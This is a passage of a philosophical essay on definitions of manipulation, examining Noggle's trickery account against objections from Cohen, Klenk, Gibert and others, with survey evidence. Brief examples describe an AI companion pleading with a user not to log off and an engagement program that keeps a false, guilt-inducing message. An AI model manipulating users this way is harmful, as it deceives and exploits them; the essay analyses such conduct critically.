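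Two large replication projects have cast doubt on the psychology behind this. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of fresh cookies gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Many smaller studies seemed to confirm the effect. But in 2016, a replication project led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported little or no effect after trying two other procedures in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants.

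These results count against the idea of a limited resource that a few minutes of effort can drain. They are weaker evidence about a whole weekend of nagging, which could exhaust people in more familiar ways, such as by keeping them awake. But Noggle's theory doesn't depend on ego depletion. The father in the table gives in on the first evening, before he has resisted anything, because giving in brings immediate relief, while the benefit of holding out comes later.

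### When it makes sense to give in

The second teenager follows his father from room to room, rings him at work and wakes the baby. Relief from this is worth 12 to the father, so giving in is better than holding out, however far in advance he compares them. He could calmly decide ten days beforehand to buy the phone if his son starts nagging. He makes no mistake in buying it and isn't akratic, so according to the Mistake Account, the nagging isn't manipulation.

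This result is odd because the second boy does the same thing as the first, for the same reason. He only does more of it and does it better, yet that seems to be why he no longer counts as manipulating his father.

One reply Noggle could give is that the second boy may still have been *trying* to get his father to act against his better judgment. If so, he acted manipulatively even though his father's choice was sensible, like a liar whose lie happens to be true. This reply works for a boy who has no idea how much his father hates noise, but not for one who knows precisely and sets out to make buying the phone the reasonable thing to do.

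Alternatively, the second boy might be coercing his father, which is plausible in extreme cases but not in mild ones. Keeping someone awake for three nights to get what you want is close to using force. But giving in is the better choice from every distance even if relief is worth only slightly more than 10, and a father who buys a phone to avoid a mildly unpleasant weekend hasn't been coerced.

The most promising reply relies on the earlier distinction between changing a person's mind and arranging her situation. In his 2021 survey, Noggle notes that a manipulator can make it rational for the target to do what he wants by arranging her situation, as the malingerer did with the psychiatrist. Noggle could say that the second boy has done the same to his father, and that the Mistake Account covers only manipulation that acts on the mind. This would mean that the two boys are manipulating their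 fathers in different senses, which may be right.

The line between the two boys also depends on when the father makes up his mind. If relief is worth 8, the formula ranks giving in higher when he considers the matter ten days ahead, but ranks holding out higher when he considers it twelve days ahead. Noggle needs to say which ranking represents the father's real judgment. The natural answer is to ignore the delays and compare 8 with 10, which makes giving in a mistake. But someone might reasonably care a little about getting relief sooner, and the theory has no standard for how much is too much.

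Cohen's objections to the akrasia claim start from the same difficulty. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which you and your partner are discussing a family camping trip that you don't want to go on. Your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You correctly judge that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen thinks that your partner has clearly manipulated you by pressure, but that you made no mistake in giving in and may even have been wise to do so.

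Noggle could again say that your partner manipulated your situation rather than your mind. This fits the case, since your situation now includes two hopeful children. But the same reply applies to emotional blackmail. If Tonya values Irving's friendship more than she values doing Y, his threat to end it makes X the rational choice for her. The better a friend he has been, the more likely this is. So excluding every case in which the influencer really changes what it is best to do would exclude many of the most effective instances of emotional blackmail, one of the tactics the Mistake Account was supposed to explain.

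In another of Cohen's cases, a friend is wavering between two options only because he finds decisions hard. The first option is clearly best by his own standards, and he will clearly choose it eventually. You fear he will miss his chance, so you rush and badger him until he shouts that he'll take it. Cohen calls this manipulation by pressure without any mistake. Noggle has a better reply to this case. You have helped your friend act on his own judgment, which is the opposite of making him akratic, and Noggle has always regarded pushiness as a separate fault from manipulation. It is at least unclear whether the friend could complain of anything worse than pushiness.

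Cohen also doubts that overreaction to an incentive is what makes it manipulative. An offer of sex may seem manipulative where an equally strong offer of money does not. Withdrawing encouragement from someone tends to look manipulative, while withdrawing welfare payments tends to look coercive, even if the psychological effects are similar. Noggle might answer that people are especially prone to act against their judgment for the sake of sex or approval. That may be true in general, but in the cases Cohen asks us to imagine, the two incentives affect the target equally, and some difference still seems to remain.

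Cohen's last objection is that giving in to pressure isn't always a mistake, even when the pressure is too weak to justify it. People constantly face small social pressures, and he thinks it is a virtue to let others sway us sometimes, because we may be wrong and they may see something they can't explain at the moment. Suppose a man's colleagues badger him into coming out for a drink when he thinks he should go home and work. He goes against his judgment, but a person who never did so would be rather rigid.

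This argument is weaker than the camping trip example, because a good disposition can produce mistakes on particular occasions. It is good to trust one's friends, for instance, but people who do will sometimes believe a lie. Still, Cohen is right to question whether acting against one's judgment is always wrong, since the judgment itself may be bad, as it was for the man who had resolved to eat nothing for three weeks.

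Noggle himself says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether the akrasia claim will convince people. The claim seems right about small pressures that get disproportionate results, as in the cases of Ruth's visitor, the first teenager, or an AI companion that keeps asking a user not to log off. Pressure that works by making compliance worthwhile still needs another explanation. Cohen concludes that no definition will cover all the cases, and treats manipulation as a cluster of more or less similar influences.

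### Is manipulation bad because mistakes are bad?

In 1996 Noggle argued that manipulation is wrong because it treats people as less than rational and moral agents. His recent theory gives a simpler explanation, that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. This applies to pressure as well as to trickery. The first father has a complaint even if the phone turns out to be useful, because his son got him to do something he had good reason not to do.

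One worry is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and a mistake isn't one. Suppose Tonya misreads a timetable and misses the last train. Now suppose she reads it correctly, but Irving persuades her that the trains run until midnight because he wants her to stay. In both cases she makes the same mistake and spends an uncomfortable night on a sofa, but only in the second has anyone wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the more general form of this objection to Cohen, who questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is bad.

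Noggle could compare mistakes with injuries. A broken leg is bad whether you fall downstairs or someone pushes you. The person who pushes you wrongs you because he deliberately causes something bad, and the broken leg itself doesn't have to be bad in any special way. This is a fair answer, but it explains less well why people resent manipulation that leaves them better off, or why a failed attempt is insulting. Noggle's earlier explanation, that manipulators treat people as machines, accounts for both better, as does Massimo Renzo's view that a manipulator takes over a person's own capacity to make decisions and uses it for the manipulator's purposes. It seems Noggle could combine one of these with the claim about mistakes, although his explanation would then be less simple.

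Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation as such is bad. His exchange with Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* consists of four articles. Its editors, De Marco and Davies, explain that each author presents his view and then responds to the other's. Noggle's opening article sets out the four main elements of the Mistake Account, according to the journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). Cohen's opposing article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, has two main steps.

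Cohen first argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, meaning that there isn't always something wrong with it that other considerations would have to outweigh. He thinks that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He then argues that manipulation isn't bad in itself either, because it is so important to a good human life. He says it works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand one another where rational argument would fail or make things worse. For example, someone might soothe a nervous colleague's insecurities by non-rational means so that they can talk.

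The first step depends heavily on the cases in the previous part of the dispute. If every case of manipulation involves an induced mistake, that mistake could be the feature Cohen says is missing, but the camping trip rules this out if it is a counterexample. The second step is less convincing. Pain is also indispensable to human life, since people who can't feel it tend to injure themselves badly, but being in pain is still bad. Noggle also would not count all of Cohen's examples as manipulation, because someone who calms a colleague's unreasonable fears is moving those fears toward their ideal.

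Noggle grants in the encyclopedia that "manipulation" is vague enough for us to use it as broadly as Cohen does. He adds that even with a neutral definition, we would still have to explain why the bad cases are morally bad.

Sophie Gibert argued in a 2023 paper that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right of the target's, and that the infringement, rather than the manipulation itself, makes it wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply by Parmer (2024), describes the cases Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe so that he starts taking bad shots. Both women make someone reason worse, and on the Mistake Account they also induce mistakes. Gibert thinks neither does anything even slightly wrong.

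Parmer replies that people disagree about many of these tactics, so Gibert's intuitions don't settle much. Where the tactics are acceptable, it may be because the conventions of a game or a negotiation allow them, and manipulation could still be wrong by default. Parmer makes a similar point about Gibert's case of a police negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert notes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is normally wrong.

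In a harder case for Gibert, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert agrees that this is wrong and explains it by a right not to be misled. Parmer calls the explanation ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and it would be very difficult to devise one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them. This is a good objection. If the rights that explain wrongful trickery are rights against being misled, Gibert's view and the trickery account differ less than they seem to.

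Gibert's view is easier to apply to some kinds of pressure. Ruth has a right to make the salesman leave her house, and once she has asked him to go, he infringes it by staying. We don't need to ask whether her signature was a mistake. But Irving has every right to end a friendship, so it isn't obvious which of Tonya's rights he infringes by threatening to do so. Gibert's formula, as Parmer quotes it, also covers only influence that works by some means other than providing additional reasons. Irving's threat gives Tonya an additional reason to do X, since she will lose him if she doesn't. Taken literally, the formula excludes emotional blackmail, and Gibert would have to explain what is wrong with it in some other way, perhaps as something similar to coercion but milder.

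## Do the main counterexamples defeat the trickery account?

Pressure tactics are the best-known problem for the trickery account, but some critics think it also fails in cases without pressure. Klenk describes two politicians and a cafeteria manager who seem to manipulate people without leading them into any fault. If he is right, manipulation doesn't require trickery. Shlomo Cohen agrees, and adds that people can trick each other without manipulating each other, which would make the account too broad as well as too narrow.

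### The politician who provokes justified anger

Klenk's first politician is convinced that voters are irrational. He makes sexist remarks to provoke angry protests from his opponents, and he succeeds. The protests dismay his supporters and some undecided voters, which helps his cause. He seems to have manipulated his opponents, but anger is a fitting response to sexist remarks, so he doesn't appear to have moved them away from any ideal.

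This argument relies on an objective standard for whether the anger is fitting, whereas Noggle's account uses the influencer's own standard. If the politician sincerely believes what he said, he presumably thinks his opponents have no good reason to be angry. In that case, he is trying to make them feel an emotion he considers unfitting, which is manipulative on Noggle's account.

So the counterexample works only if the politician privately agrees that his remarks are offensive. Even then, a fitting emotion can distort attention, as Jill's worry about her job did when Jack brought it up. The politician may hope that his opponents will be too angry to ask whether a public row will help him. Noggle already had an ideal for salience, so this reply doesn't require a new one.

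Some opponents may ask that question and protest anyway because they think somebody has to object. They haven't made a mistake. The politician has used their principles much as the malingerer used the hospital's rules, and Noggle could say that the politician maneuvered them. This seems fair, since they would probably complain that he had put them in an impossible position, not that he had interfered with their thinking.

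The undecided voters are also his targets. He wants them to support him because his opponents look hysterical, and he presumably knows this is a poor reason to choose a candidate. He therefore acts manipulatively toward them, whether or not he also manipulates the protesters.

### The politician who gives good arguments

A second politician finds that voters care about the environment. She doesn't care about it at all, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, as the ideals for belief require.

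The obvious reply is that the voters also form a false belief about her, as religious voters did about the candidate who quoted Scripture. Her arguments show that the environment matters, but not that she is the right person to protect it. The voters think she is because they also believe that she shares their concern and will stand by it when it becomes inconvenient.

Klenk anticipates a reply of this kind, that the voters might be violating a norm against acting on disingenuous influences. He objects that manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone violate a norm about not being manipulated, which is close to circular. But a trickery theorist doesn't need that norm. The belief that the candidate cares about the environment is faulty because it is false, and we can explain this without mentioning manipulation.

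A better objection is that she may owe the voters no information about her motives. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) argues that withholding information isn't deception unless there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is Nicole, who asks her neighbour Isaac to make her a shelf. Isaac used to be proud of his carpentry, and has felt worthless since a stroke. He thinks Nicole wants his help, but her real aim is to help him. Cohen says she manipulates Isaac without deceiving him, because neighbours don't normally expect to hear all of each other's motives.

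The trickery theorist can accept this. The account requires an attempt to cause a fault, which need not be deception in Cohen's sense, and Nicole does intend Isaac to be wrong about why she came. The politician's case therefore depends on whether she intends the voters to think that she cares. Suppose she tells them that she is indifferent to the environment but will vote for their policies to keep her seat. She no longer seems to be manipulating anyone, though her arguments are just as good and she still doesn't care. She is like a barrister who argues well for a client she dislikes. The original case apparently looked manipulative because of the pretence, and the trickery account can explain that.

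Gorin's story about James, who argued his cousin Jacques out of his faith and into suicide, is a harder test because James's motives have no bearing on whether God exists. If James thinks an atheist's life can be worth living, he is leading Jacques to a conclusion he himself considers false, so the trickery account still counts this as manipulation. If he agrees with Jacques that an atheist's life can't be worth living, he isn't leading him into anything he regards as a mistake, and the account would have to condemn him for something other than manipulation.

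### The salad at eye level

In Klenk's third case, a school cafeteria manager knows that children eat more of whatever he puts in certain places, so he puts the healthy food there. Klenk considers this manipulation, even though the manager wants the children to eat well, not to choose badly. At most, Klenk says, the manager accepts their irrational way of choosing as a side effect.

The distinction between aims and side effects doesn't help Klenk much here. The bank swindler wants his victim's savings and doesn't want her to have a false belief for its own sake, but he still intends her to have it because his plan depends on it. The manager's plan likewise depends on the children responding to where the food is. If that response is a fault, the manager intends it as a means.

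It is less clear that being swayed by salience is a fault. As Cohen reports, Noggle argued in 2018 that a nudge is manipulative if it works by making an irrelevant fact more salient, and he applied this to cafeterias. Cohen replies that creatures with limited attention have to give more of it to whatever is in front of them. Someone with a short lunch break may sensibly take the first acceptable dish rather than look for a slightly nicer one.

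Cohen concludes that the manager manipulates people without causing a fault. But his point also makes it easier to deny that this is manipulation. A child who has no particular wish for lunch, and reasonably takes what is nearest, has little to complain about. She would have more to complain about if she came in wanting pasta for good reasons and the manager was counting on her to forget them. A trickery theorist can distinguish these cases without broadening the account, but only by giving up Noggle's general verdict on cafeterias.

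### Does the account need norms for influencers?

Klenk expects defenders of the account to repair it one case at a time, and he thinks the repairs will ruin it. The original account mentions only norms for the target, such as believing what is true. He argues that defenders will have to add norms for the influencer, such as having honest intentions, to explain the environmental politician. The account would then be less simple. Worse, the norms for targets would be unnecessary, because the norms for influencers would explain every case by themselves. Klenk instead proposes a single norm for influencers, which manipulators violate by not caring whether their method reveals reasons to the target.

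This charge does not apply to the replies given so far, because they rely only on truth, relevance and fittingness. It has some force elsewhere, though. Whether Bill manipulated Ben by not mentioning the promotion seemed to depend on what Ben could expect him to disclose, which is a norm for influencers.

Some of Cohen's cases raise the same problem, but one is easy to answer. Freud thought psychoanalysis works partly by getting patients to transfer to the therapist the love they once felt for a parent. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation, even if it cures them. Noggle can agree, because the love is itself unfitting and he already counts putting someone into a non-ideal state as manipulation, even when this is a step toward a better one.

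Another case is more difficult. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Rather than leave it to chance, Daphne persuades Gabby to choose B, then C, and finally D, giving reasonable arguments at every step. Gabby never learns of the plan, but she ends up with D, which she was always happy to have.

Daphne's plan has no bearing on whether D suits Gabby, so it is hard to say that she hid a relevant fact. If this is manipulation, Daphne's attitude seems to explain why, since she treats Gabby like a pawn. The best available reply is that Daphne was only being patient, like a teacher with a lesson plan, but this is less convincing than the replies to Klenk's cases.

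### Is every lie manipulation?

Noggle's account counts every lie as manipulative, but Cohen argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. In one of his examples, a passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but he is in a bad mood and says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but Cohen doesn't think he has manipulated anyone, because manipulators pay attention to how their targets think and draw them into a scheme. Smith doesn't want to think about the passer-by at all.

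Cohen has two further arguments that someone can deceive without manipulating, but neither affects Noggle's definition. Some philosophers believe that people can deceive each other unintentionally. Cohen also imagines Larry, who tells believable false stories for the pleasure of inventing them and doesn't care what effect they have on anyone. Noggle can accept that both may be cases of deception without manipulation. His definition requires a manipulator to be trying to cause a fault, which Larry isn't doing.

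Smith is trying to cause a false belief, so his case is a real test of the trickery account. Ordinary usage seems to support Cohen here, because "he didn't manipulate me, he just lied" sounds perfectly sensible. If people avoided calling Smith's lie manipulation only because "lie" is more specific, that sentence would sound as mistaken as "it isn't a rectangle, it's just a square."

Cohen's explanation of the difference is less convincing. He says that deception gives a person's judgment false content, while manipulation interferes with its form, or how it works. This fits Smith, but the bank swindler also supplies false content, and his victim reasons quite well from it. Cohen could reply that the swindler has to understand his victim well enough to know that she will want to help the police. But then the difference between deception and manipulation depends on how well the liar has to understand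 the victim.

Cohen partly accepts this. He thinks that misleading people with truths is a better model of manipulation than lying, because the speaker has to work out how the listener will interpret the words. Suppose you wrongly think it is Wednesday. On his view, I may be manipulating you if I say truthfully that Nicky isn't home on Wednesdays, but I may not be if I simply lie that she is out. Since I give you the same false belief for the same purpose either way, it isn't a serious fault in the trickery account that it treats the two cases alike.

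Cohen's examples of manipulation without deception support the trickery account. A company makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen sees no deception because the colour isn't an assertion, but the customers still have a false belief. He also cites research on people who ask to go first at a photocopier. Saying "because I have to make some copies" worked as well as saying they were in a rush. The statement is true, but it is no reason to let someone go first, since everyone in the queue has to make copies. On a trickery account, the speaker gets the listener to treat it as a reason.

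### Temptations and interview clothes

The account may also seem to count too many temptations as manipulative. A friend who talks you into leaving your desk for a day's sailing is tempting you, in the ordinary sense. But on Noggle's account she acts manipulatively only if she is trying to get you to go while you still judge that you should stay. Usually she thinks you will agree that it was a good idea.

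A host who presses cake on a guest, knowing the guest has decided to give up sugar, may well meet the definition. He is doing on a small scale what Adams did to Wilson with alcohol. Calling him manipulative sounds harsh, but an act can be manipulative without being very bad.

Cohen's example of people who dress well for a job interview is a better counterexample. Noggle himself doubts that they are manipulating anyone, but Cohen says that an interviewer who judges a candidate by a good suit falls at least as far short of the ideals as the cafeteria customers, whom Noggle does consider manipulated. Cohen concludes that whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it breaks the norms that people accept in practice, and that no definition could capture all these norms.

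A simpler reply is that interviewers expect candidates to dress up and can allow for it, so a suit doesn't usually mislead them. A candidate who came in gardening clothes might give a less accurate impression. This reply mentions a convention, but only as a fact about what the interviewer will infer. We also need to know the conventions of English to tell whether someone has lied, and that doesn't make lying impossible to define.

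### Giving up the definition

These replies save the account from most of the counterexamples, but not from Smith and Daphne or some of the pressure cases. One response is to stop looking for a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". The term is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation, but none of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

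Cohen (2025) develops this idea into a theory in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*. He argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are so mixed together in ordinary life that we can't identify manipulation by contrasting them. In his view, as the features of an influence gradually change, we reach a point where we start to see it as manipulation. We then see one person as operating another like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". Noggle also compared manipulation to moving levers, but he did so to illustrate a definition, whereas Cohen thinks the metaphor makes up the concept.

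Cohen lists ten criteria that affect whether we see an influence in this way. The first two are the kind and strength of the intention behind it. The next four are whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, and hides what he is doing. The last four are how the influence affects the target, whether the influencer acts for his own sake, whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little influence people would normally expect in the situation. No criterion is necessary, and the more a case meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

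Iago meets almost all of Cohen's criteria. Smith meets very few, so he is a liar but not much of a manipulator. Daphne meets several, because she hides her plan, benefits from it and uses Gabby as a pawn, even though Gabby makes no mistake. Cohen can also explain why competent philosophers disagree about the man who sends travellers to Minsk. If the case meets some criteria and not others, there may be no correct answer.

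The drawback is that the theory gives little help with disputed cases. Suppose two people disagree about the cafeteria. One points out that the manager exploits a psychological tendency, and the other that he does it for the children's sake. Both points matter under Cohen's criteria, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them. He thinks perception settles the question, and these two people perceive the case differently. With Noggle's account, they would at least know to find out what the manager thinks will happen in the children's minds and whether he considers it a mistake.

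A cluster account is also harder to test. A counterexample can refute a definition, but almost any case will meet some of the ten criteria and fail others. And if nothing is common to all manipulation, there may be no single explanation of what is wrong with it. Cohen doesn't mind this, since he denies that manipulation is typically bad. People who think it usually is bad will want to know which of the ten criteria make it bad.

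A more modest option is to set the definition aside for practical purposes. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. This avoids arguing over what counts as manipulation. The trickery account would still have a use, because the feature would often be that the influence leads people into mistakes.

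### What do ordinary people call manipulation?

Both sides appeal to what people would naturally say, so surveys ought to help. In *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, the psychologist Magda Osman asked 399 people from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States for examples of situations in which someone had used research on the unconscious to influence their behaviour. Two further groups, of 198 and 100 people, rated a selection of the examples. They rated conscious control higher than unconscious influence for political examples, and lower for therapy.

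An article on Medical Xpress (2023) breaks down answers from a 2018 study in the same four countries. About 45 per cent of the examples concerned marketing and advertising, especially subliminal advertising, while 19 per cent concerned research, such as the use of placebos, and 7 per cent concerned political campaigns.

A larger study, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, collected personal experiences from 961 people in 27 countries. Marketing again made up 45 per cent of these, followed by research and media at 11 per cent each. Participants generally believed that they had kept some free choice even when someone had manipulated them. Their age, education, religiosity, politics and place of residence didn't reliably predict their ratings.

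In *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, three groups of 222, 377 and 283 people rated contexts that the researchers supplied. Their ratings again depended little on individual differences but considerably on the wording of the task. People rated research and therapy as the most common settings for manipulation when they thought about it in general, but chose media and marketing when they thought about their own experience.

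The agreement across countries gives some reason to think that philosophers' intuitions aren't merely Western. But all of these studies were about manipulation outside awareness, so they can't show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden, or whether they would count an open guilt trip as manipulation. They are slightly more useful against the literal bypass account, since people who believe they kept some free choice presumably don't think someone bypassed their deliberation altogether.

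One example in the Medical Xpress article is awkward for trickery accounts. Shops can pipe the smell of fresh bread outside to draw people in. If the shop sells fresh bread, the smell needn't give anyone a false belief, and a customer may be right to want some. People who call this manipulation seem to be thinking of an influence they didn't agree to, not of a mistake. However, a question about unconscious influence would naturally prompt such examples.

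Two other studies asked for ratings of manipulativeness without this restriction. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, participants rated statements and headlines from 1 to 7. One item told them not to trust an economist about inflation because of a fine for reckless driving, an irrelevant consideration. Items that discredited people in this way averaged 4.69, while neutral counterparts, such as a headline about economists explaining recessions, averaged 3.59. Items that scapegoated a group averaged 4.49, and their neutral counterparts averaged 3.79. People seem to respond to some of the faults that trickery accounts describe, though not very strongly, and they rated even the neutral items near the middle of the scale. The items also differed in tone, which may explain part of the gap.

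*The honesty behind tears* tested how people judge someone who cries. In situations designed to suggest manipulation, tears raised the average rating of manipulativeness from 3.99 to 4.44. In other situations, they raised it only from 3.40 to 3.58. This fits Noggle's claim that the same behaviour can be manipulative in one case and not in another, but it fits Cohen's theory equally well.

None of this settles what people would say about Smith, Daphne or the cafeteria. A better test would be to describe the same influence to several groups, changing one detail at a time: whether the resulting belief is true, whether the influencer thinks it is true, and whether the target can see what is going on. If ratings of manipulation depended mostly on whether the influencer thinks the belief is true, that would support Noggle's version of the trickery account. If every detail made some difference and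 none was decisive, Cohen's cluster would better describe how people use the word.

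## Can a person or an AI system manipulate without intending to mislead?

Noggle's version of the trickery account assumes that influencers have a view about which beliefs are true and which emotions are fitting, but some don't. Suppose a third alarm salesman visits Ruth. The first believed burglars threatened her, and the second believed she was safe. The third has never looked at a crime figure or wondered how frightened anyone should be. He has noticed that a certain story about a break-in gets people to sign, so he tells it at every door.

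On the ideal-deviation account, he acts manipulatively only if he is trying to make Ruth more frightened than he thinks she should be. He has no opinion about how frightened she should be, so he seems not to be acting manipulatively. But if the cynic manipulates Ruth, it would be strange to excuse this man because he never thought about it.

### Recklessness and Joan's presents

Marcia Baron argued in a 2014 paper that manipulation doesn't require an intention to lead anyone astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough to aim to get another person to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, and that manipulators need not be aware of having this aim. The third salesman fits her description.

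Noggle could reply by extending his parallel with lying. Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say without caring whether it is true. Bullshitters aren't lying, because they aren't trying to get anyone to believe something they think is false. Perhaps the third salesman likewise isn't manipulating Ruth, but doing something related that deserves its own name. This reply is consistent, but it classifies him differently from the cynic, even though both seem to wrong Ruth in the same way. Noggle thought manipulation was wrong because it treats a person as less than a rational agent, and the third salesman does this at least as much as the cynic.

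Alternatively, Noggle could say that the salesman does know that his story would frighten Ruth just as much if she lived on the safest street in the country. If fear should ideally respond to evidence of danger, he is knowingly moving her away from an ideal. But Noggle's 1996 list doesn't include that ideal, and adding it might mean that a sincere campaigner who tells a vivid story because statistics bore people also counts as manipulative.

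Kate Manne uses the example of Joan to raise a different problem. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives when they pay her less attention than she thinks they should, and the presents make them feel guilty. In Manne's telling, Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne later suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

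If Joan has an unconscious intention, a definition that mentions attempts can still cover her, since people can attempt things without admitting it to themselves. But her case weakens Noggle's argument that the influencer-relative standard lets people tell when they are acting manipulatively, because she can't tell that she is.

Another problem for Noggle is that his account lets Joan decide how much guilt is fitting. She believes that her relatives neglect her, so she presumably thinks they ought to feel guilty. By her own standard, then, the presents move them toward the ideal, and she wouldn't count as manipulative even if she had consciously planned the whole thing.

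Noggle also points out in the encyclopedia that an intention requirement might exclude young children and people for whom manipulation has become a habit or part of their personality. Klenk objects that the trickery account doesn't settle whether a manipulator must have the ideals explicitly in mind. The account probably shouldn't require this. A four-year-old who fakes a stomach ache to avoid nursery has no theory of belief, but he wants his mother to think that his stomach hurts, and he knows it doesn't, which seems to be enough. The case is less clear for a two-year-old who has learned that crying louder gets him what he wants.

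### Defining manipulation as carelessness

Klenk makes carelessness the whole of manipulation. In *(Online) manipulation*, he gives two conditions, which are necessary and jointly sufficient for acting manipulatively:

1. The influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

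The second condition concerns the choice of method. Parents may know that a child has excellent reasons to brush her teeth and still pick whatever method gets her to do it. In Klenk's view, they act manipulatively, though often permissibly. He thinks a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, as an argument can, if it makes the target more likely to act on her reasons because she recognizes them. So the health ministry isn't manipulating smokers if it chose the photograph of a diseased lung to help them appreciate the danger.

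This negligence account easily counts the third salesman as a manipulator, since he would tell his story whether or not it revealed anything about burglary. It also explains unintended manipulation. Klenk says that people who sulk, charm or pressure others may simply be consumed by a need to get their way, without planning to mislead anyone or trying very hard to be persuasive. Joan could well be like this.

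Klenk presents his account as a development of the trickery account. Both judge an act by the influencer's state of mind, and someone who doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons will often give people bad reasons. Klenk's account is even closer to Claudia Mills's, except that it drops her requirement that the manipulator know the reasons are bad.

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, but the comparison fits Iago badly. Frankfurt contrasted bullshitters with liars, who care about the truth because they want to keep it from someone. Iago is like the liar, because he pays close attention to Othello's reasons for trusting Desdemona and would never use a method that revealed them. Klenk can still count Iago as a manipulator by calling anyone who doesn't aim to reveal reasons careless, but then "careless" covers both indifference to revealing reasons and determined opposition to it.

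Klenk considers a case of careless influence that does no harm, in which a marketer puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the lives of the people who read it. Klenk thinks this isn't manipulation, because his condition is about the marketer's method and not about concern for other people's goals. But the condition also depends on what the marketer would otherwise have done. If he would happily have used a picture of a laughing family had it sold more medicine, he is indifferent to whether his method reveals reasons, and Klenk's account implies that he is manipulating people with a list of true and relevant facts.

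Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and joking friends often manipulate each other, and says manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. In *(Online) manipulation* he also allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. So the account covers a father who gets his toddler into the bath by singing as well as a robber. To separate the objectionable cases from the rest, it needs a further theory about which influences are appropriate, as the loosest bypass accounts do.

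Baron's word "reckless" suggests a narrower account. Drivers are reckless only if they ignore a danger, so a man who drives around an empty field with his eyes shut isn't reckless. A trickery account could say that people act manipulatively if they try to lead someone into a fault, or if they try to influence her while ignoring a serious risk of leading her into one. This includes the third salesman, and Joan if her presents are likely to make her relatives feel guiltier than they should. It excludes the poster and the bath song, which carry little risk of leading anyone into a fault.

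With this amendment, the trickery account covers reckless influencers, but it needs an objective standard to judge some of them. The third salesman has no view about how frightened Ruth should be, so we can't use his view to decide whether he risked frightening her too much. We have to judge that by the real danger, or at least by the evidence he could have looked up.

### An algorithm that keeps what works

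Some influencers have no view because they have no mind, or none that anyone has found. Suppose a company wants people to spend longer on its app. An engineer writes a program that shows a short message to each user who is about to leave, and records how much longer the user stays. The program regularly drops the messages with the lowest averages and generates variations on the others. After a month, its records include these invented results:

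| Message | Average extra minutes |
|---|---|
| See you tomorrow | 0.2 |
| Three new posts since you arrived | 1.1 |
| Your friends will notice that you've gone | 2.6 |

The program keeps the third message. It is false for nearly everyone who sees it, and it works by making them feel guilty about closing an app. If an employee had written it for that purpose, she would clearly have been acting manipulatively. But the program stores a number with each message and has no information about friends.

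One response is that manipulation doesn't require an intention. Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, cites Amanda and Noel Sharkey as taking this approach to deception. On their view, a machine has deceived people if they come away from it with false ideas, whether or not it can intend anything. This approach is too simple for manipulation in general. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) describes Alice, who feels dissatisfied with her life after looking at photographs of her friends at parties. Brandon happens to message her at that moment to suggest a concert, and she agrees without thinking clearly. Brandon didn't know what state she was in, and nobody would say he manipulated her.

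Jessica Pepp and three colleagues recognized this problem and tried to solve it without bringing intentions back. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* summarizes their approach with a similar example, in which someone triggers a man called Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship, without manipulating him. They propose, as Graff quotes, that a behaviour manipulates people only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way. The app meets this condition, since it shows its third message because that message keeps people from leaving, whereas Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood.

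*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University post by Klenk, makes much the same distinction. Klenk separates accidental influence from influence that has a function, such as YouTube's recommendations, which serve to keep people watching. He suggests looking for manipulation in the second group, even where nobody intended the result.

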